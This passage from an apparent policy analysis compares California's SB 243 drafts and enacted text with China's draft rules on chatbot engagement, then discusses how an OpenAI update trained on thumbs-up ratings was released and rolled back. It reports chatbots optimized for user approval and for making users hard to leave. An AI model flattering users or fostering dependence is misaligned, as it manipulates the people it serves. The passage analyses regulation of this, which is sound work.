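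| SB 243, earlier drafts | unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use | possibly, depending on the courts |
| SB 243 as enacted | disclosure, self-harm and protection of minors | no, apart from content about self-harm |
| China's draft rules | dependence as a design goal, long sessions and obstacles to leaving | yes, if a regulator can prove the goal |

Under the enacted California law, a company could train a chatbot solely to maximize minutes of use, as long as it met the requirements on disclosure, self-harm and minors. Break reminders may help some people, but they have to counteract training that makes the chatbot hard to leave. They also don't help a user who returns ten times a day for a few minutes each time.

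A ban on engagement-based training targets probably would not have stopped the April update. The training signal that OpenAI added came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which record approval rather than time spent or return visits. OpenAI considered return visits later, when it compared finished versions and chose one to release. A rule would have to cover that choice as well as the training, and require evidence beyond users' immediate approval, since the released version, HH, had that too. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, and a regulator could ask to see the long-term results before a release.
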